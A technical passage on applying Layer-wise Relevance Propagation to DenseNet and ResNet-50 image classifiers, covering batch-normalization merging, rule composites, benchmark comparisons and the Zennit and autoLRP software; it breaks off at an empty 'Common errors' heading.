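The stacking of channels in a DenseNet needs no propagation rule of its own. LRP computes the relevance of the whole stack, cuts it into pieces according to which layer produced each channel, and returns each piece to that layer. If $x_k$ is the output of layer *k*, its relevance is

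$$R_{x_k} = \sum_{l > k} R_{x_k \leftarrow l}$$

where *l* runs over the later layers in the block and the layer that follows the block. DenseNet-121 has a block of 24 layers, so the output of the first one collects relevance from 24 places: the other 23 layers and the one after the block. Nothing is counted twice, because each of these layers divides only its own relevance.

Batch normalization is harder to handle here than in a ResNet. Each layer in a dense block applies its steps in this order:

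1. normalization and ReLU
2. a 1×1 convolution
3. normalization and ReLU
4. a 3×3 convolution, whose output joins the stack.

In a DenseNet layer, the second normalization directly follows a convolution and can merge into it, as in a ResNet. The first cannot merge into the convolutions before it, because it receives channels from many of them and each also feeds other layers. For example, if a convolution outputs 5, one later layer might normalize this to 4, with a scale of 2 and a shift of −6, while another normalizes it to −3, with a scale of −1 and a shift of 2. No single change to the convolution's weights could produce both values.

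In *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision*, a GitHub discussion about the LRP library Zennit, one contributor writes that LRP does not work correctly on a DenseNet without canonization, and that using the epsilon rule at the normalization layers gives slightly better results.

### Moving normalization past the ReLU

The remaining option is to merge the first normalization forwards, into the 1×1 convolution that follows it. A ReLU lies between them, so Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalization and the ReLU, which requires a modified ReLU with a different threshold for each channel.

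Let $t = -c/g$ be the input for which normalization outputs zero. Then $g x + c = g(x - t)$, and

$$\max(0,\; g x + c) = \begin{cases} g\,(\max(x, t) - t) & \text{if } g > 0\\ g\,(\min(x, t) - t) & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

Since $-g t = c$, both cases have the form $g\,h(x) + c$, where

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} \max(x, t) & \text{if } g > 0\\ \min(x, t) & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

This *h* is the thresholded ReLU. Normalization followed by an ordinary ReLU gives the same result as the thresholded ReLU followed by normalization.

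For example, if the scale is 2 and the shift is −6, the threshold is 3. In the original order, normalization turns an input of 5 into 2 × 5 − 6 = 4, and the ReLU leaves it at 4. In the new order, the thresholded ReLU leaves the input at 5, and normalization then turns it into 4. For an input of 1, normalization in the original order gives −4, which the ReLU sets to 0. In the new order, the thresholded ReLU raises the input to 3, which normalization also turns into 0.

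The published formula has the wrong sign for negative scales. It keeps *x* when *x* < −*t*, but the condition should be *x* < *t*. With a scale of −2 and a shift of 6, the threshold is again 3, and an input of 1 should give 4. Because 1 is not below −3, the published formula returns the threshold instead, and the result is 0. The error appears in both the 2022 preprint by Pahde and colleagues and their 2023 workshop paper. It may be only a misprint, but software that used the formula would change the network's logits whenever the scale was negative and the input lay between −*t* and *t*. Comparing the logits before and after canonization would reveal the error.

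After the swap, normalization sits directly before the convolution, and the two can merge:

$$\sum_i w_{ij}\,(g_i h_i + c_i) + b_j = \sum_i (w_{ij}\,g_i)\,h_i + \Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,c_i\Big)$$

In this order, each scale belongs to an input channel rather than an output channel, and the shifts of all the inputs go into the bias. As a result, the shares can change even if every scale is positive. For example, if a channel has a scale of 2, a shift of −6, a weight of 1 and an input of 5, it contributes 4 to the original convolution. In the merged convolution it contributes 10, and the bias includes the remaining −6.

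When a channel is inactive, for example with an input of 1, the original ReLU outputs 0, so the channel contributes nothing and gets no relevance. In the merged network, the thresholded ReLU outputs 3, which contributes 6. The −6 in the bias cancels this contribution, but the positive-only rule can still give the channel relevance. If LRP passes that relevance back through the thresholded ReLU unchanged, as it does with an ordinary ReLU, the relevance reaches an input that could have been 0 or 2 without affecting the output.

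Pahde and colleagues do not discuss this side effect. Their derivation shows that merging leaves the logits unchanged. The argument for merging in a ResNet is that the new weights show each input's effect on the neuron, but this does not fully apply to a DenseNet. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether merging improves DenseNet heatmaps.

### Padding and the order of merging

Merging forwards also causes a problem at the borders of a grid. A 3×3 convolution usually pads its input with zeros so that the output grid keeps its size. The original network adds these zeros after normalization, so they don't contain the shift that the real cells do. A single bias would wrongly add the shift for the zeros as well.

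Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a 3×3 grid, a normalization layer that adds 1 to every cell, and a 2×2 convolution whose weights are all 1. With padding one cell wide, the output has 4×4 cells. The shift adds 4 to each of the four middle cells, where the window covers only cells from the original grid, but it adds 1 at the corners and 2 along the rest of the border. A single bias of 4 would be correct for only four of the 16 outputs. In a DenseNet-121, the last block works on 7×7 grids, where 24 of the 49 cells lie on the border.

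They give every output cell its own bias. The program computes these biases once, by passing a grid filled with the shifts through the original convolution. Guillemot and colleagues had derived formulas for merging normalization into the convolution that follows it, but these use one bias per channel, which is exact only without padding. For other kinds of normalization, whose numbers vary by position, they proposed rewriting the convolution as a fully connected layer with a separate bias for every output. That would also handle the border, but they did not test it.

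Whether the border problem arises in a dense block depends on the order of merging. In 2022, Galip Ümit Yolcu, a co-author of the canonization paper, proposed code for Zennit on GitHub, *Densenet canonizations*, that offers two orders. The first merges normalization backwards wherever it directly follows a convolution, then moves the remaining normalization layers forwards past their ReLUs. Inside the blocks, only 1×1 convolutions receive a forward merge, and these need no padding. The second order starts with the forward merges, so it merges the second normalization of each layer into the 3×3 convolution and needs the grid of biases.

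The network's last normalization comes before a ReLU, average pooling and the linear layer. After it swaps places with the ReLU, it can also move past the pooling, because scaling and shifting values before averaging them gives the same result as scaling and shifting their average.

Both orders produce networks with the same logits, but their layers differ, so their heatmaps can differ too. Canonization thus doesn't fully restore implementation invariance, since a DenseNet's heatmap can depend on which equivalent network replaces the original. Yolcu writes that both orders removed the artifacts from the heatmaps and that the first seemed better quantitatively, but he gives no figures. The paper describes merging forwards throughout the dense blocks, which fits the second order.

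### What merging changed on ImageNet

Pahde and colleagues compared heatmaps from original and merged networks for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with up to 640 photographs per class. They used pretrained networks and the same three composites (assignments of propagation rules to layers) as in their Pascal VOC comparison. One composite uses the positive-only rule throughout. The other two use the epsilon rule in the final linear layer but differ in the convolutions, where the epsilon-plus composite uses the positive-only rule and the other uses α = 2 and β = −1.

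With the epsilon-plus composite, merging changed the scores as follows:

| Measure | Better if | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | high | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Faithfulness correlation | high | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Mass accuracy | high | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Rank accuracy | high | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
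| Sparseness | high | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Average sensitivity | low | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.19 |
| Maximum sensitivity | low | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 1.23 → 0.21 |

For the two ResNets, merging made the heatmaps sparser and put more relevance inside the object's box. It did not make them more faithful, as measured by AOPC, and made them slightly less stable. In the ResNet-50, mass accuracy rose by four points while rank accuracy fell by one. This could happen if merging mainly strengthened a few pixels that were already among the most relevant, so the gain in mass accuracy is only modest evidence of better localization.

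Merging had similar effects on the ResNet-50 with the α = 2, β = −1 composite. Sparseness rose from 0.71 to 0.81 and mass accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77, while AOPC stayed at 0.37. Average sensitivity worsened from 0.25 to 0.30, and the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.04 to 0.01. AOPC did not improve for ResNets with either of these composites, although Pahde and colleagues write that merging generally improves faithfulness.

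Merging made a much larger difference to the ResNet-50 when every layer used the positive-only rule. Pahde and colleagues found that AOPC rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and average sensitivity fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Mass and rank accuracy also improved, though sparseness fell from 0.72 to 0.64. This composite differs from epsilon-plus only in the final linear layer, which has no normalization after it. The ResNet-18's AOPC stayed at 0.29, and Pahde and colleagues do not explain the contrast.

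The DenseNet results are clearer. With epsilon-plus, merging brought the DenseNet-121's average sensitivity close to that of the ResNet-50. AOPC and both localization measures improved under all three composites. The larger DenseNet-161 gave almost the same results. With epsilon-plus, its AOPC rose from 0.25 to 0.32 and its average sensitivity fell from 0.62 to 0.18. DenseNets also gained more than ResNets in a test on Pascal VOC photographs. Any relevance that the thresholded ReLU sends to inactive channels evidently does less damage than leaving the normalization layers unmerged. But sparseness fell slightly in the DenseNet-121 under every composite, and the heatmaps for different classes became more alike.

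The interpretation of these figures on merging depends on how the original networks handled normalization. The published composites assign rules to convolutions and fully connected layers but not to normalization layers, so merging is being compared with the software's default for those layers. Pahde and colleagues did not test the epsilon rule there, for example, which might have narrowed the gap.

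The ResNet comparison may include a second change. According to Pahde and colleagues, Zennit needs a separate rewriting step before it can apply a rule at the additions in skip connections. They do not say whether the unmerged ResNets also went through this step. If the unmerged ResNets did not, part of the difference in the ResNet scores comes from the additions rather than from batch normalization.

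Merging can also make heatmaps worse. EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, applies normalization directly after its convolutions, so it merges as easily as a ResNet. But under the composite with α = 2 and β = −1, merging lowered its AOPC from 0.29 to 0.20, its mass accuracy from 0.79 to 0.73 and its rank accuracy from 0.72 to 0.65. Before merging, this composite had matched epsilon-plus on AOPC (0.29 against 0.28) and beaten it on mass accuracy (0.79 against 0.69). Pahde and colleagues conclude that the composite suits EfficientNets poorly, but it became a poor choice only after merging. A rule that works well on the original network therefore needs retesting on the merged one.

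## Which rule should each layer use?

Merging batch normalization into the convolutions leaves a ResNet-50 with 53 convolutions and one linear layer, and each needs a propagation rule. Early applications of LRP used the same rule for every layer. By 2019 many researchers had moved to composites, which assign rules to layers by type and position. Kohlbrenner and colleagues noted that the only support for this change was how the heatmaps looked, so they measured its effect.

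### What the heatmaps look like

One photograph shows a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With the basic rule in every layer of a VGG-16, the heatmaps for both classes are covered in fine, noisy detail and mark mostly the same areas. The positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) gives smoother heatmaps, but these also hardly change with the class. A composite gives each animal a distinct heatmap, with both red and blue regions.

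Setting α = 2 and β = −1 tends to give sparse heatmaps with red and blue outlines. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) tuned α and β separately for each layer of a VGG-16. Tuning for sparseness produced similar outlines, with sharp red and blue object boundaries, while tuning for faithfulness or stability produced broad regions.

A row of neurons at the edge of an object helps explain these differences. Suppose each neuron gets a positive contribution from the input directly below it and equal negative contributions from that input's two neighbors. For each unit of relevance, the positive-only rule sends 1 to the input below and nothing to the neighbors. With α = 2 and β = −1, the input below gets 2 and each neighbor gets −0.5. If the neurons inside the object have a relevance of 1 and those outside have 0, the inputs receive:

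| Rule | Inside | Inside | Inside, at the edge | Outside, at the edge | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only, any number of layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 2, after one layer | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| α = 2, after two layers | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | −1.75 | 0.25 |

Well inside the object, the positive and negative parts from neighboring neurons add up to 1 again. At the edge they don't, so the last input inside the object becomes deeper red and the first one outside it becomes blue. The second layer strengthens this outline.

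If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 4, −1 and −1, the basic rule and the α = 2 rule both send back 2, −0.5 and −0.5. If the contributions are 2.1, −1 and −1, the α = 2 rule sends back the same amounts, but the basic rule sends back 21, −10 and −10. The α = 2 rule gives regular outlines because it amplifies relevance by the same factor at every neuron. That factor varies from neuron to neuron under the basic rule, which makes the heatmap noisy. Brightness adds to the noise at the pixels, because two neighboring pixels with the same gradient get relevances of opposite signs if one is lighter than average and the other darker.

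In a convolution, several neighboring inputs usually contribute positively. The positive-only rule spreads relevance over all of them, layer after layer, and no negative shares cancel it, so its heatmaps show smooth regions.

### How a composite separates two classes

In a ResNet-50, the weights that distinguish one class from another are all in the final linear layer. Suppose this layer has only three input channels, which respond to dog faces, cat faces and fur, and each has a mean activation of 2. The weights for "dog" are 2, −1 and 1, and those for "cat" are −1, 2 and 1. Both logits are then 4, and the channels receive:

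| Class | Rule in the linear layer | Dog faces | Cat faces | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Epsilon, with a tiny ε | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Cat | Epsilon, with a tiny ε | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog | Positive-only | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Cat | Positive-only | 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Convolutions that use the positive-only rule keep the sign of the relevance they receive, so if the linear layer above them uses the epsilon rule, the cat's face tends to be blue (negative) in the "dog" heatmap. If the linear layer also uses the positive-only rule, the cat's face gets no negative relevance, and the fur of both animals is red in both the "cat" and "dog" heatmaps.

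In this composite, blue marks only pixels that activated channels counting against the class, as long as the additions in the skip connections do not reverse any signs. A pixel that suppressed a useful channel gets no relevance for doing so, because the positive-only rule ignores negative contributions. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 in the convolutions includes this suppression, but the resulting red and blue outlines mix both kinds of evidence.

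### Composites for a ResNet-50

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual recipe for feedforward networks. Fully connected layers near the output use the epsilon rule with a small ε or the basic rule, convolutions use an alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2, and the input layer uses the flat or z-B rule. Zennit provides several versions of it, which assign these rules to a ResNet-50:

| Composite | First convolution | Other 52 convolutions | Linear layer |
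|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | Positive-only | Positive-only | Epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Flat | Positive-only | Epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | α = 2, β = −1 | α = 2, β = −1 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Flat | α = 2, β = −1 | Epsilon |
| EpsilonGammaBox | z-B | Gamma | Epsilon |

The first convolution often gets its own rule, either flat or z-B, because negative pixel values can lead to very small denominators under the gamma rule. The master's thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) shows that, for a photograph of a castle, using the z-B rule at the pixels and the basic rule everywhere else makes the heatmap much less noisy than using the basic rule throughout.

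Other composites change the rule gradually with depth. Bermúdez Schettino lists two, both with the z-B rule at the pixels. One uses γ = 0.25 in the lower layers, ε = 0.25 further up and the basic rule at the top. The other lowers γ from 0.5 near the pixels to 0.25, then 0.1, then 0. Both emphasize positive contributions near the pixels and treat positive and negative contributions equally near the output. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reasons for such choices are theoretical and that nobody has rigorously validated them. The layer numbers in these composites don't apply to a ResNet-50, so anyone using them there has to decide which blocks count as low, middle and high.

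### Using the flat rule in more layers

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also varied how many layers of VGG-16 use the flat rule. Without it, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights details such as the fur pattern. The heatmap is coarser when the lowest three convolutions use the flat rule, and it shows only the general region of the cat when all convolution and pooling layers do.

This happens because the flat rule spreads relevance over a neuron's whole window, whatever the window contains. If two layers in a row have windows three inputs wide, a neuron's relevance reaches five neighboring inputs, in shares of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. It becomes a soft blob centered on the neuron, and every further layer widens the blob. In a ResNet-50, the blob from one neuron would be:

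- 7 pixels wide if only the first convolution uses the flat rule
- 11 pixels wide if max pooling uses it too
- up to 35 pixels wide if the first three bottleneck blocks also use it.

The flat rule also gives every channel in a window the same share, so the heatmap no longer depends on which patterns the network detected in those layers, only on where it detected them.

When all the convolution and pooling layers of VGG-16 use the flat rule, the heatmap resembles a class activation map, which is a class-weighted sum of the last convolutional channels, enlarged to the size of the photograph. In a ResNet-50, using the basic rule in the linear layer and the average pooling gives exactly this kind of weighted sum at each of the 49 cells of the last grid. Using the flat rule in the layers below would only blur and enlarge that map.

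Coarser heatmaps can still be useful. Kohlbrenner and colleagues mention earlier studies that used the flat rule in several layers to compare networks of different depths or to make heatmaps easier to read.

### Localization on VGG-16 and CaffeNet

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the effect of composites on a VGG-16, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and on a CaffeNet, using about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. Many of the VOC photographs contain objects of several classes, so the set yielded about 15,000 image-class pairs. Hiding the object affected both networks more than hiding the background, so localization, meaning how well the relevance falls on the object, is a reasonable test here.

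The table shows μ, the fraction of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, and μ<sub>w</sub>, which corrects for the size of the box. The composites use epsilon or the basic rule in the fully connected layers:

| Rules | VGG-16, μ | VGG-16, μ<sub>w</sub> | CaffeNet, μ | CaffeNet, μ<sub>w</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat input layer | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.532 | 2.72 |
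| Composite, α = 2 | 0.693 | 1.80 | 0.504 | 2.48 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat input layer | 0.690 | 1.70 | 0.535 | 2.60 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.690 | 1.70 | 0.539 | 2.66 |
| α = 2 everywhere | 0.706 | 1.70 | 0.452 | 1.84 |
| α = 1 everywhere | 0.699 | 1.61 | 0.403 | 1.49 |
| Basic rule everywhere | 0.632 | 1.35 | 0.480 | 2.13 |
| Uniform map | 0.547 | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 |

On CaffeNet, all four composites beat all three single rules. The positive-only rule does worst because it marks every object in the photograph, while the test counts only those of one class. Replacing it with epsilon or the basic rule in the fully connected layers raises μ from 0.403 to 0.539.

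The VGG-16 results are less clear, although Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that composites consistently outperform the other methods. On μ, using α = 2 everywhere beats three of the four composites. Only the composite with α = 2 and a flat input layer leads on both measures. Composites have a clearer advantage for small objects. Where the box covers at most a quarter of the image, the leading composite puts 39.7% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 33.2% for α = 2 everywhere and 12.8% for a uniform map. Class-specific rules gain less on the full set because the average box covers more than half of an ImageNet image and few images have a second labeled object that the heatmap could wrongly highlight.

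Using the flat rule at the input layer helped on both networks with α = 2, but not with α = 1. With α = 2, an input layer sends out 2 positive units and 1 negative unit for each unit of relevance it receives. The flat rule prevents this last amplification. With α = 1 there is no such amplification, so the flat rule only moves relevance within each window.

The basic rule ranks above both single alpha-beta rules on CaffeNet and below them on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its weak result on VGG-16 to that network's greater depth, which makes the gradient noisier. ResNet-50 is deeper still, but unlike the two tested networks, it has skip connections and batch normalization.

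### Searching for better settings

In their 2022 search on a VGG-13, Pahde and colleagues divided the layers into four groups: low, middle and high convolutions, and fully connected layers. They tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each group, for 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and ran each combination with and without merged batch normalization.

Stability depended mainly on γ in the low convolutions, the ones nearest the pixels. The similarity between heatmaps for different classes depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers, as expected if class differences enter there. Merging batch normalization also changed which γ in the low convolutions was best for faithfulness.

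For each value of γ in one group, Pahde and colleagues averaged the scores over all settings of the other three groups, so the curves do not show whether a good value for one group depends on the others. Faithfulness, localization and sparseness were each best at a different setting, so a user has to decide what the heatmap is for before choosing one.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm instead of a fixed grid of values to tune each layer of a VGG-16 on a batch of 64 images. The algorithm repeatedly generates new settings near the best ones so far. With the alpha-beta rule, it raised sparseness to 0.67, compared with 0.49 for the basic rule, and lowered average sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.27. The baselines did not include any of the usual composites, so these gains don't show that tuning every layer is better than using EpsilonPlus.

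The reported faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but they report 1.46 for their method and 2.24 for LIME, another explanation method, so their program must have calculated something else. Their observation about outlines and broad regions does not depend on these scores.

### A search on ResNet-50 itself

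In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched for the best rules on a ResNet-50 and judged them by pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little to its predictions. They measured the relevance of each of the 26,560 filters (sets of weights that each produce one channel) and removed the least relevant ones first. If accuracy stays high, the relevances correctly identified filters that the network doesn't need.

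The test used three ImageNet classes at a time, with ten reference images per class, and 20 random repetitions. The search could choose separate rules for the first quarter of the hidden layers, the middle half, the last quarter and the final linear layer. For the ResNet-50, the best choice was the epsilon rule everywhere, with ε = 0.000001:

| Method | Mean accuracy over all pruning rates | Filters removed at 95% of original accuracy |
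|---|---|---|
| Epsilon everywhere | 0.72 | 45% |
| "Faithful" composite | 0.71 | 45% |
| Positive-only everywhere | 0.67 | 27% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 15% |
| Random order | 0.37 | 5% |

Epsilon may still not be the best rule for heatmaps. Hatefi and colleagues sum each filter's relevance over all positions in its channel, so noise with opposite signs largely cancels. The noise remains visible in a heatmap, which shows each position separately. They also warn that rules tuned for pruning may not give reliable heatmaps. Their best pruning composite produced noisier and less faithful heatmaps for a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, than a composite designed for heatmaps.

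The near tie between the "faithful" composite and the best setting may mean little. Hatefi and colleagues credit this composite to Kohlbrenner and colleagues but describe it with the rules swapped, using the positive-only rule in the fully connected layers and epsilon in the convolutions. In a ResNet-50, that version differs from using epsilon in every layer only in the final linear layer, so similar scores would not be surprising. If the description is a misprint, the usual composite did almost as well as the best setting.

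### What carries over to ResNet-50

The heatmap types seem to carry over from VGG networks to ResNets. On a ResNet-18 with merged batch normalization, Pahde and colleagues measured:

| Rules | Sparseness | Mass accuracy | Average sensitivity | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only everywhere | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Positive-only, epsilon in the linear layer | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
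| α = 2, epsilon in the linear layer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A ResNet has only one fully connected layer, compared with three in a VGG-16, but changing the rule in that layer still lowers the similarity between classes from 0.97 to 0.70. Setting α = 2 in the convolutions makes the heatmaps sparser but less stable, as it does on the VGG-16.

Setting α = 2 is riskier in deeper networks because each layer can triple the absolute amount of relevance. The longest path through a ResNet-50 has 49 convolutions, compared with 13 in a VGG-16. Montavon, Samek and Müller reported in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet but α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

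The gamma rule is less certain to carry over. Nyiri and Gibaru got very poor images with it on a ResNet-50 and left it out of their comparison. The problem may have come from their software or from applying the rule to negative pixel values, rather than from the rule itself. Their software also overflowed with the epsilon rule unless ε was greater than 1, whereas Hatefi and colleagues used a value a million times smaller on the same architecture. Bermúdez Schettino found that LRP code without proper safeguards against small denominators can ruin the heatmap for one image and produce a valid one for another, so a single good heatmap does not show that an implementation is stable.

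Hatefi and colleagues noticed a checkerboard pattern in their ResNet-50 heatmaps and attributed it to the skip connections. VGG networks have no skip connections, so they can't be used to test whether the flat rule hides this pattern. If the pattern comes from the 1×1 convolutions that skip grid cells, its dots are at least 8 pixels apart. Using the flat rule in the first convolution spreads relevance over only 7 pixels, so it cannot hide the pattern completely. Using the flat rule through the first three bottleneck blocks should blur the finer dots, but also much of the object's detail.

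For a ResNet-50 with merged batch normalization, EpsilonPlus is the best-supported starting point, because its results on ResNets are class-specific and fairly stable. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 is an alternative when sparse heatmaps matter more than stability. The case for using the flat or z-B rule in the first convolution comes from results on VGG-16 and CaffeNet and from the arithmetic of the rules, so it is worth comparing ResNet-50 heatmaps with and without it. Tuning γ separately for each layer of a ResNet-50 would mean choosing 54 values, and the search on VGG-13 suggests that the best values would depend on the measure used to select them.

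## How is LRP run on these networks in software?

Running the EpsilonPlus composite on a merged ResNet-50 takes about ten lines of code with the Python library Zennit. Most of the steps aren't visible in that code, and a mistake in one of them can produce a plausible heatmap instead of an error message.

### The procedure in PyTorch

Zennit builds on PyTorch, a framework for programming neural networks, and torchvision supplies pretrained networks for it. For torchvision's ResNet-50, the steps are:

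1. Load the trained weights and switch the network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalization uses its frozen statistics.
2. Resize the photograph, crop it to 224×224 pixels and normalize its colors as in training.
3. Merge each batch normalization layer into the convolution before it.
4. Replace the addition at the end of each bottleneck block with a separate module, so that it can have a propagation rule.
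5. Assign a rule to every layer with a composite.
6. Run the image through the network and choose a start value for one class, with zero for the other 999.
7. Run the backward pass from the start value to the pixels.
8. Add up the three color channels and undo the changes to the network.

Adapted to ResNet-50 and EpsilonPlus, the code in Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* comes down to this:

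```python
model = resnet50(weights=ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
composite = EpsilonPlus(canonizers=[ResNetCanonizer()])
start = torch.eye(1000)[[c]]        # 1 for class c, 0 for the rest

with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
    logits, relevance = attributor(image, start)

heatmap = relevance.sum(1)          # add up the color channels
```

This code sets the starting relevance to one. Zennit's example script, *feed_forward.py*, multiplies the same vector by the network's output, so it starts from the logit instead, which is safer when the logit is negative.

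Users can easily run LRP on an untrained network by accident. The tutorial's switch for trained weights is off by default, so its ResNet-18 assigns a photograph of a lighthouse (class 437) to class 931. The example script also uses random weights unless the user supplies a parameter file. LRP runs the same way on any weights, so the prediction needs checking first.

The short example on Zennit's package page never switches the model to evaluation mode, so batch normalization would standardize each channel with the current batch's statistics, even after merging.

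### How Zennit replaces the gradient

PyTorch computes gradients by working backwards through the network, and LRP propagates relevance in the same direction. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that the library overwrites the gradient at individual modules, PyTorch's building blocks for layers such as convolutions and ReLUs. It does this with hooks, small functions that PyTorch calls when data or gradients pass through a module. In the forward pass, the hooks record the module's input and output. In the backward pass, they treat the incoming gradient as the relevance of the output, apply the propagation rule and return the relevance of the input. PyTorch then returns each pixel's relevance in place of its gradient.

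Zennit cannot attach a hook to an operation outside a module. The plain gradient still applies there, as it does at any module for which the composite has no rule. For some operations this is what LRP needs, but for others it is wrong. If the relevance of the output is 1, the inputs receive:

| Operation | Plain gradient | Intended for LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling of 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | the same |
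| Stacking channels | each keeps its own relevance | the same |
| Addition of 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Average pooling of 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Batch normalization with a scale of −2 | −2 | merge with the convolution |

In torchvision's ResNet, the addition is written in the block's forward function, which defines what the block computes. Zennit's `ResNetCanonizer` merges batch normalization and replaces the forward function with one that calls a `Sum` module. The ready-made LRP composites use the proportional split at this module. EpsilonPlus therefore combines that split with the positive-only rule in the residual branch, as in the two-input block where one input received a relevance of −2. Blue regions in its heatmaps can come from the additions as well as from the final linear layer. Adding an entry for `Sum` to the composite changes the split, and the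 example script has an option that sends no relevance through the skip connections.

Custom composites can omit this rule. Zennit's documentation lists EpsilonPlus's layer types and rules but leaves out `Sum`, so copying the list for a ResNet sends the full relevance down both paths. The same happens in the tutorial's ResNet-18 example without a canonizer, although the tutorial says relevance is divided equally. Each path gets all the relevance instead of half, which inflates the total but doesn't change the scaled heatmap.

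Leaving batch normalization without a rule does more harm, because the plain gradient multiplies each channel's relevance by the layer's scale. This changes the balance between channels and reverses the sign wherever the scale is negative. If Pahde and colleagues used this default for their unmerged networks, part of the improvement they found from merging comes from avoiding this error.

### DenseNet support

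Zennit's canonizers for VGG and ResNet don't work on DenseNet-121, which a user asked about on GitHub in September 2022. Both merge a convolution with a normalization layer that directly follows it in the list of modules. In a dense block, the last convolution of one layer comes right before the first normalization of the next in this list, although the network concatenates channels between the two. The convolution outputs 32 channels and the normalization takes at least 96, so they cannot be merged. Galip Ümit Yolcu's pull request adds a check that the sizes match.

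Yolcu's code also fixes a problem at the top of the network. Torchvision's DenseNet applies its last ReLU and its average pooling in the forward function, so Zennit applies no rule to either. The pooling then spreads relevance evenly over the 7×7 grid, and the ReLU removes whatever lands on inactive cells, so the heatmap loses some information about where the evidence was. For example, if four cells have activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, each gets a quarter of the relevance, and the half that lands on the two inactive cells is lost. Yolcu's code turns both operations into modules, but the temporary solution in the earlier discussion, which applies the epsilon rule to batch normalization, doesn't.

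The pull request was still open in September 2025, and Zennit 1.0.0 has ready-made canonizers only for VGG and ResNet. To merge a DenseNet's normalization layers, users have to take the code from the pull request and probably update it, since the reviewer asked for changes to match Zennit's newer merging code.

### Binder's code and autoLRP

Alexander Binder, a co-author of the 2015 paper on LRP, published PyTorch code that builds a second ResNet for the explanation. His script *copy_resnet_wrap_poolnconv_v6.py* copies the trained layers into this network, merges batch normalization, and wraps each layer in a function with an ordinary forward pass and an LRP backward pass. The additions become modules that use the epsilon rule, which is close to Zennit's proportional split. If a convolution or linear layer has no listed rule, the helper file *lrp_general6* stops with an error, whereas Zennit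 continues with the plain gradient.

The two programs can give different heatmaps even with the same rules, because Binder's example ignores the biases of the convolutions, while Zennit includes them by default. For example, if a merged neuron has input contributions of 1 and −2, a bias of 3 and a relevance of 2, the positive-only rule gives the first input 0.5 with the bias and 2 without it.

The version of ResNet-50 also affects the heatmap. When a block halves the grid's height and width, the original network does this in the first 1×1 convolution of the residual branch, while torchvision's version does it in the 3×3 convolution, a difference described in a comment in Binder's code. In the original, the residual branch and the shortcut therefore skip the same three quarters of the cells. Those cells cannot influence the logit, so a grid of dots in the relevance at that layer would be correct.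 In torchvision's version, the 3×3 windows cover every cell, so a strong grid pattern is harder to justify.

autoLRP, which Waleed Alasad released in 2026, avoids modules altogether. PyTorch records every operation of the forward pass in order to compute gradients, and autoLRP attaches its rules to this record. An addition in a forward function is then as accessible as a convolution, and the user doesn't have to rewrite the network. The program also reports an error if an operation has no rule.

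autoLRP solves the problem of hidden operations but not the batch normalization problem. It leaves the network as it is, so normalization remains a separate step and negative scales can still misdirect relevance. Merging each normalization layer into its convolution before running autoLRP would be safer. The image classifiers among autoLRP's main examples are a VGG-16 and a vision transformer, so they don't show how well it handles a ResNet.

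LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per heatmap, plus extra computation for the rules. Zennit's example script averages the results of 20 passes for Integrated Gradients, and also for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. The script also switches off the gradients of the weights, since LRP only needs the values for the pixels. Computing each rule through automatic differentiation is convenient, but kaifishr (2021) warns that it can be much slower and use much more memory than writing out the formula directly.

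### Common errors

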